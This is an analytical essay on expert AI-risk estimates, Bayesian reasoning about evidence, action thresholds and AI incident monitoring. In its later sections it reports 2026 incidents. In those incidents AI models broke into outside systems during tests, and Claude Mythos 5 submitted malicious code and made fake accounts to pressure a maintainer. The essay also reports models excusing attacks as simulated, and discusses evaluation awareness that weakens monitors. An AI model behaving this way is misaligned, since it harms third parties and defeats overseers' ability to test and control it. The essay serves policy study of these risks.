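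O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that doing so implies researchers can see the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the 2023 survey. The criticism is partly fair, because a question about extinction prompts people to think about extinction. But open questions are biased too, towards whatever is in the news or in the respondent's own work, and we can't learn how likely researchers think a catastrophe is without asking them.

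### Chances of catastrophe by 2030

The most detailed estimates for the next few years come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

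The experts considered 24 risks and rated the ones they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they considered each level over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the panel's average estimates for four of the highest-rated risks.

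| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

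These numbers are much less alarming given how "catastrophic" was defined. Saeri and colleagues included any outcome that caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. A loss of that size is a society-scale harm but hardly a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. They had first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks were already costing more than that every year. An expert could reach the new threshold by adding up five years of fraud at $20 billion a year, without imagining a single disaster.

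Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the difference must come from who took part, but much of it comes from how the harm is defined.

The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. A biological weapon designed with AI, for instance, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had a 5% chance, assuming independence would give a misleading 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate a total and warn readers not to infer one.

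The difference between the two scenarios may be more useful than either set of numbers. The experts thought that sensible, affordable measures would cut the largest risks by nearly half, so even people who consider AI very dangerous expect ordinary precautions to achieve a lot. But the study did not specify the measures, and each expert may have imagined different ones. Business as usual is also an assumption rather than a forecast. Since the study, there have been new precautions, such as the EU's power to enforce its rules on the largest models, and new reasons for concern, such as the break-ins of summer 2026.

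### Smaller groups with special knowledge

National-security officials know less than AI researchers about how models work but more about how governments behave in a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) examined what these practitioners believe AI can do, because misjudging it could lead them to rely on it too much in some areas and too little in others. The results, published in the Institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, show that most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work, within a few years, and superintelligence soon afterwards. A sizeable minority feared that AI would escape human control, with very harmful results.

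The institute's Mariami Tkeshelashvili also described respondents as very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. This could mean anything from a stray program on a rented server to the end of human government, and only the second would be an existential catastrophe. The respondents' confidence also may not reflect knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that people one step removed from a technology tend to be more certain about it than the people who build it.

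Researchers who work on self-improving AI are closer to the subject. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

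That 80% is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The interviewers found some participants by searching for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion", others through workshops on related subjects, and the rest through personal contacts and recommendations. People who write about intelligence explosions are likely to think the subject matters. The participants' reasons are more informative than the count. Academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the companies did. The company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to want a job at such a company.

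Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, outside experts will increasingly base their estimates on models that the companies have already surpassed. Conitzer argues that nobody yet has a clear theoretical framework for thinking about how self-improvement is likely to turn out.

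### Why the answers differ

A survey's result depends on how the researchers average the answers, as well as on the wording. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is almost 16% because one very worried person pulls it up. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean makes more sense as a group's combined estimate if everyone in the group is equally likely to be right, since it takes the size of extreme answers into account. Saeri and colleagues reported means, so a reader who compares their figures with the 2023 median will overestimate the difference.

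Survey results also depend on who replies. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023, and the response rate at University College London was 7.6%. Suppose 10% of all researchers are very worried about AI and are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about it. About 18% of respondents will then be very worried. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by paying participants and revealing little about the subject beforehand, and their checks found no sign of a large bias. Only about 10% of their respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers did not dominate the sample.

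Selection bias was harder for Saeri and colleagues to avoid, because they wanted specialists in AI risk. People who study a danger tend to rate it as serious, partly because they know more about it and partly because people who already worry about it are more likely to study it. Some of the panelists had also nominated themselves.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains much of the scepticism about existential risk from AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated".

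Many respondents had never encountered the main ideas. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some shared subgoals, such as self-preservation. It underlies much of the argument about power-seeking, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

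However, the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It also doesn't show whether familiarity or worry came first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme in the field, and they were both the most familiar with the ideas and the most worried.

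Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about dangerous technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This doesn't support the idea that ignorance causes scepticism, but it doesn't refute it either, because a few minutes' reading can't teach someone a literature. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale: researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of extremely bad outcomes. The pattern is probably real, but its cause is unclear.

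### Wanting a slowdown

Newspapers sometimes present surveys of what people want as if they measured danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress.

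The two surveys don't measure the same thing, though opinion may well have shifted between them. A researcher might feel happier if AI advanced more slowly but still oppose any law to slow it. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who would accept a few months' delay with people who want a ban.

The American public is at least as wary. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. These results aren't estimates of the probability of catastrophe, since someone might want AI to slow down because of jobs, electricity prices or their children's homework.

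### What 10% in ten years means

The estimates that attract the most attention come from individuals. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon gave a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He also said that many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Common Dreams. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. At the extremes, Field cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero.

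Coxon and Nanda know far more than most people about the systems they worked on, so their estimates deserve attention. But two people who speak out are a small and unusual sample. An anonymous survey is also a better guide to colleagues' private fears than one person's impression.

An estimate is much easier to understand when it has a deadline. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which is roughly the chance that an American in their early sixties will die in the next year. Most people of that age rightly expect to survive the year, and many of them have life insurance.

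The risk can vary from year to year. Someone who thinks today's systems are too weak to cause extinction might put nearly all of the 10% in the last few years of the decade. An estimate with no deadline is even harder to interpret, since 10% by 2036 and 10% by 2300 are very different claims.

If everyone is still alive in 2027, that will also be almost no evidence that Coxon was wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we live in a world where AI is certain to kill everyone within a decade, with each of the ten years equally likely. After one year without extinction, that chance falls only to about 9%.

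### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. They consider three ways to arrive at a probability:

- *Counting past cases.* An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident because there have been millions of them. No technology has ever made humanity extinct, and nobody agrees on which past events resemble the case of AI closely enough to count.
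- *Calculating from a theory.* Astronomers can work out an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth from the laws of motion. No comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do.
- *Judgement.* This is all that remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it amounts to putting a number on a feeling.

A person's judgement can still be reliable if they have a good record, as some weather forecasters do. But the record has to come from similar questions, and very rare events leave little record to judge by. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated dangers a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks worse, but the result could still be luck, because their estimates implied an 8% chance of seeing no disasters. Estimates of extinction risk can't be tested even this much.

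Disagreement among forecasters supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In a 2022 tournament described by Grace and colleagues, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as high. Members of the public gave much lower estimates of existential risk from AI when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds, and their answers to different versions of the question were nearly a million times apart.

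One reply is that governments can't avoid estimating the risk. A government that declines to fund a safety programme has in effect judged the danger too small to justify the cost, and refusing to give a number just makes that judgement harder to criticise. Using words instead is no safer, because readers can interpret them very differently, as they did the CIA's "serious possibility".

Another reply is that a crowd can be more accurate than its members because individual errors cancel out. Grace and colleagues make this point but concede that it may not make their own results accurate. Errors cancel only when they point in different directions. If the wording of a question pushes everyone the same way, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

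Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction, because nobody can show that 3% is a better estimate of the risk than 0.4%. A policy that makes sense at only one of those figures therefore has very little support. They sensibly recommend policies that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates. Their argument is weaker for smaller harms over a few years. Criminals already use AI, so forecasters can at least start from the number and cost of past attacks, and their forecasts can soon be checked against what happens.

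### A record on the wrong question

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how quickly AI improves. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable mathematical theorems, but by late 2026 it was proving major theorems.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end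 of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

The superforecasters' excellent general record did not carry over to AI. This weakens the popular argument for calm that relies on that record to support their 0.38% estimate. If they expected AI to improve much more slowly than it has, they may also have underestimated the danger or expected it too late.

Todd's results are a strong reason to expect capable systems sooner, but only a moderate reason to raise an estimate of catastrophe. They don't show that the people with higher estimates are right, because revenue and test scores bear only on hazardous capability, the first link in the chain. Someone could predict every model release to the month without knowing whether hospitals will restore their systems after an attack or whether governments will shut down a dangerous product in time. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, for example, was much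 better on technology than on society. Faster progress could also help defenders.

### How far new evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change an estimate. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI systems are dangerous in a particular way, for example that the next generation will often attack outside computers when doing so helps them finish a task. A test then produces a worrying result that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

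If you think before the test that the danger has a 5% chance of being real, then it is real in 50 of 1,000 worlds that look the same to you. If the worrying result appears in 80% of those 50 worlds and 40% of the 950 safe ones, it appears in 40 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones. After seeing the result, your estimate should rise from 5% to 40 in 420, or about 9.5%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't doubles the first number. The odds become 2 to 19, or 2 chances in 21.

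Many people would react more strongly than this, or not at all. The result nearly doubles the estimate, so dismissing it would be a mistake, but the danger is still probably not real. Someone who started at 50% would move to 67% on the same evidence, and the two people would still disagree even though neither had reasoned badly.

If the test had gone well, the estimate should have fallen to 1.7%, because a good result appears in 10 of the dangerous worlds and 570 of the safe ones. Anyone who would treat a bad result as proof of danger and a good one as proof that the system is hiding something has stopped learning from tests. Good results are less reassuring when models can recognise tests. The right way to allow for this is to decide beforehand how often a dangerous system would pass, and then accept the smaller drop in the estimate.

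It is hard to judge how much more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. When AI models broke into outside organisations in summer 2026, some people took the break-ins as a sign that the systems are hard to control. Others thought careless companies would have had such break-ins whatever their systems were like. If the break-ins were equally likely whether or not AI is hard to control, they should not change anyone's estimate of how controllable it is. Arguing about how likely the evidence was under each view is more productive than arguing about the final percentage, because each side has to say what it would have expected to see.

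Three independent results, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, would raise a 5% estimate to about 30%. Three results with a shared cause should raise it less. For example, several companies disclosed break-ins within weeks of each other, but some may have looked for them only because OpenAI had just announced one. Ten news stories about one incident should count as one piece of evidence.

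### Stating an expectation

"I'm worried about AI" and "it's all hype" can both survive any event whatever. A useful expectation names an event, a date and a range of probabilities, and then says what would move the range. For a cyberattack on the electricity supply, it might look like this:

- *Event:* AI agents carry out an attack that leaves at least a million people without power for at least 24 hours.
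- *Date:* by 31 December 2030.
- *Range:* 5% to 20%.
- *What would raise it:* investigators confirm that an AI agent has reached the controls of a real grid, even if it did no damage.
- *What would lower it:* over two years of staged attacks with the best available models, electricity companies regularly detect the intruders and shut them out.

The percentages are only an illustration, and a reader who knows more about power grids should replace them. The rest of the statement lets other people check it. The event is specific enough that an opponent would have to agree it had happened. The statement leaves out claims about civilisation collapsing afterwards, which need their own estimate.

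The width of the range shows how firmly the person holds the view. Someone who has studied grids for years might say 8% to 12%, while someone who has read a few articles might say 1% to 30%. Both might use about 10% for a decision today, but the second person should expect new evidence to change their estimate much more.

For extinction by 2100, someone who takes both the superforecasters and the worried researchers seriously might give a range as wide as 0.1% to 10%. That rules out both LeCun's zero and Yampolskiy's 99%, and a narrower range would require knowledge that nobody has. It is also much harder to say what would change this estimate, since most of the evidence that could arrive in the next few years concerns the early steps toward extinction. A person can still decide in advance how to respond to that evidence. For example, they might double their estimate if an AI system kept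 itself running for a month against its developer's efforts to stop it, and halve it if developers found a way to verify a model's aims that held up when other researchers tried to defeat it.

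## What to watch for, and when to act

Deciding in advance how new evidence would change an estimate helps, but someone also has to decide how to act on that evidence. Vigilance means watching for specific signs of danger and agreeing beforehand how to respond. For example, a hospital that uses AI agents might decide that if an agent ever opens patient files it doesn't need for its task, staff will disconnect every agent the same day.

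A manager who only worries about the agents has no way to decide when to act or to find out that the worry was unnecessary. Constant alarm is no better, because a hospital that treats every odd output as an emergency will either give up its agents or, more likely, stop reading the warnings.

People should agree early on how to respond to warning signs, because a company a week from a big launch is a poor judge of whether a strange test result matters.

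### The action threshold

Suppose the hospital could spend $2 million to isolate its records from its AI agents, which would prevent an outage costing $100 million. If it spends the money, it loses $2 million for certain. If it doesn't, it loses $100 million with probability p, or p × $100 million on average. Isolating the records is the cheaper choice when p is above 2%. For any precaution with cost C that would prevent a loss L, the rule is to act when

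p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. Whenever the loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%.

L is the loss the precaution would prevent, which is often only part of the damage. If isolating the records would stop only half of such outages, L falls to $50 million and the threshold rises to 4%. The $10 billion safety programme discussed earlier removed just a tenth of the risk, but its threshold was still only 1 in 1,000 because the catastrophe was so large compared with the cost.

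The rule treats losing $100 million as exactly 50 times as bad as losing $2 million. That is reasonable for a national government, but a hospital that would go bankrupt from the larger loss should act at a lower probability. The rule also assumes the choice is between acting now and never acting. If waiting is safe and research is cheap, gathering evidence first may be better. But if a precaution takes years to build, work has to start before the evidence arrives.

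### What an alarm means

Suppose 1 in 100 AI systems is dangerous (the base rate), and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but raises a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, the test catches 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises false alarms for 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Of the 1,070 alarms, 80 are real, so a system that sets off the alarm has about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous.

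The alarm is probably false, but the 7.5% chance that it is real is well above the 2% threshold, so the hospital should isolate its records. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would raise that chance to about 39%. The table applies this reasoning to three precautions, using invented ratios of loss to cost.

| Precaution | Loss prevented, as a multiple of cost | Action threshold | When to start, from a 1% estimate |
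|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of near misses | 1,000 | 0.1% | Now |
| Delaying one release for more tests | 50 | 2% | After one alarm |
| Halting development for a year | 4 | 25% | After two independent alarms |

Precautions that take little money or effort should start early, while more demanding ones need stronger warning signs. People often argue about whether it is "time to act" on AI without distinguishing between the two.

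When a danger is very rare, almost every alarm is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious, or one incident for every 2.3 million flags. Halting all training at each flag would have been absurd, but having a model read the flagged transcript takes little compute.

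Anthropic had searched more narrowly in July, checking about 141,000 transcripts, and found only three of the four break-ins because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. A detector's catch rate doesn't account for such omissions, because nobody ran the detector on the missing transcripts. AISI similarly treats its counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases.

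### The instruments and their blind spots

*Incident databases* collect reports of harm that AI has already done. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of 13 kinds of harm in each report in the public AI Incident Database, from negligible to catastrophic. The ratings agree with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But people submit the reports voluntarily, so a rise could mean more harm or just more reporting.

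The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses diffuse harms such as job losses across many companies. It would miss a chatbot that gradually persuaded a generation to quit work. To notice such harms, governments have to regularly measure unemployment, hospital admissions and the like across the population, and decide beforehand how large a change would start an investigation.

Some laws impose *reporting duties* on AI developers. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But both laws mostly define incidents by harm that has already happened, so a break-in that does no damage can fall outside them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios for *Labs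 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in September the company had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. He wanted one, and said other companies lacked one too.

*Outside evaluation* can reveal a danger before it does any harm. But the public can't tell how reassuring a pass is without knowing what the evaluators tested and how often their tests miss a danger. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before they are released. Evaluators have a reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train for them, but hiding what counts as a failure is much harder to justify.

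Commitments to act at set capability levels come closest to vigilance, because a company names a warning sign and its response in advance. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches its "Critical" risk level, it will pause development until it can build better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that level, and that OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it couldn't rule out that the model was at the Critical level for hacking. It may have judged its controls good enough. But the company that makes the promise also decides whether the condition is met, and it usually has a product it wants to release.

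Companies can also change the levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is inevitable as people learn more about the dangers. A company could make its commitment more credible by having outsiders approve any change that would let a model pass.

### Models that suspect a test

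All of these instruments work less well if people cannot see what AI systems are doing. AISI's May report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. This works only if the written reasoning shows what the model is actually doing.

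On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test. Recognising a test doesn't in itself make a model behave better during it. The main concern is how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

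Anthropic's audits partly answer that question. Investigators looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's latest models, for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changes, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing it does is real.

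Suppose half of the dangerous systems that our imaginary test would have caught now recognise the test and behave well during it. The catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. Passing the original test would have cut the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.2%, but passing the weakened test cuts it only to about 0.7%. A pass is still some evidence of safety, but it no longer justifies removing many precautions.

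Bad results remain informative. In July, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. One possible excuse is that the model believed the people were part of a simulation.

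Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a system that too easily convinces itself nobody will get hurt is dangerous whether or not it means any harm.

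### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Several weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

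The US aviation regulator and NASA then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, but not for accidents or crimes.

AI companies could use something similar. The break-in that Anthropic overlooked happened in January 2026, and nobody found it until August. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a supposedly closed simulation had a live internet connection. Spotting the January break-in at the time and telling everyone who used such tests might have prevented several later ones.

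This approach conflicts with Gabriel Weil's proposal to make companies pay large damages for near misses, because larger damages give companies more reason to conceal them. A possible compromise, based on aviation, is to waive the fine for a company that reports promptly but still require it to compensate anyone it hurt. Companies that conceal an incident should face a much larger penalty than those that admit one.

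People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets expected the rubber rings that sealed the joints to stay undamaged. On the second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of them. The shuttle returned safely from that flight and from later ones with similar damage, and managers and engineers came to accept the erosion as normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

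The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People depart from their own standards, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, noted that officials had treated a ring that burned only a third of the way through as having a threefold safety margin. But the design allowed for no burning at all, so any damage meant they didn't understand the joint. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after growing used to pieces of foam hitting the spacecraft during launch.

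In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack because it hurt nobody and did little damage, since more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe. The attack is good evidence that people could not reliably keep those agents within their limits. The lack of injuries is mainly evidence about what the agents were after and how quickly Hugging Face reacted.

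One sign of normalisation is that people respond less to each new incident of the same kind. So far, AISI has responded more strongly. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) treats the attack on the software maintainer as serious although it caused no real-world harm. AISI has also stopped routinely giving models internet access in its hacking tests.

AISI also paused its riskiest tests and named three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. This is close to vigilance as defined above, except that AISI chose its response after the incident rather than before it.

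### When nothing happens

Too many false alarms also do harm. In the imaginary test, 990 of the 1,070 alarms were false. If each false alarm delayed a useful product by a month, companies would soon press for a less sensitive test, or staff would learn to ignore the alarms.

In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The programme became a standard example of panic, but a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary can still have been a good decision. If people take precautions against many threats that each have a 2% chance of happening, about 98 in 100 of those precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

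A precaution that works can look foolish afterwards. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years finding and fixing real faults in software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Very little failed on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. Some of the spending does seem to have been unnecessary, since countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures.

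That comparison is more informative than the quiet New Year itself. For AI, developers could keep records of what their safeguards blocked, and researchers could compare companies that adopted a precaution with companies that didn't. Each costly precaution should also have an end date or a test result that would end it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Nolan describes the government's approach in those months as having few rules and little transparency. When a government doesn't say what danger it saw or what would remove that danger, outsiders can't judge whether a suspension prevented anything.

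### What the companies did after the break-ins

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its servers, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to one of its own tests. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore failed. Its response afterwards was fairly strong for a near miss. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, restricted researchers' access to it, and, according to Axios, paused parts of its work on frontier models.

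Anthropic widened its search for incidents and promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this work had begun. These evaluators can watch how a company trains its models as well as test the finished product, so a model that recognises a formal test would have more trouble misleading them. They could still come to adopt the company's views, as bank supervisors sometimes do after years of working inside a bank.

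Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The access is an easy precaution that a company can take without its rivals' permission, so it doesn't have to wait until the larger dispute over slowing down is settled.

### The calls to slow down

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One count found that 1,171 of them had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in case the research outruns people's ability to control the results. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

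Even a small chance of needing these tools can justify building them. Suppose they would cost $1 billion and would add $100 billion to the value of a slowdown if governments ever needed one. They would be worth building if the chance of needing them were above 1%. Someone who opposes any slowdown today could accept that calculation, unless they expected governments to misuse the tools.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and proposed that companies slow down now. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The plan doesn't require companies to stop training models. Within about nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

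Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account a delay could lead to many deaths. Suppose a delay led to 10 million deaths but halved the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 1 billion people. On average, it would save more lives than it lost if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 2%. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million, that threshold would be 20%. Delaying only the most dangerous research would do less harm, so the threshold would be lower.

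Amodei says companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Someone must still define the test a model has to pass. In his November essay, he proposes putting five principles into law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Until companies or legislators define such limits in measurable terms, a company could describe almost any pace of development as careful.

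In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example, and that the example is still woefully inadequate. Both objections are good reasons to want independent enforcement, but neither shows that slowing down would be a mistake.

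The main American agreement on AI safety lacks enforcement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

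### An agreement that may be illegal

Under the race model, companies have a reason to promise each other to be careful, but promises between rivals are suspect under competition law. Companies that agree to release fewer or weaker products can charge more for the ones they have. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, citing such public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

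AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit alleges harm to paying subscribers. If the companies did agree to hold back better products, that harm is real and should count against the precaution. But executives can publicly call for the same thing without having agreed to do it.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. They are right to be wary, since a broad exemption would let the richest companies decide together how fast their rivals may develop AI. Companies don't need a broad exemption to share news of a near miss. A law limiting the speed of development at every company would be safer than a private pact, because a legislature would set the terms and small competitors could object before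 it passed.

### If China does not slow down

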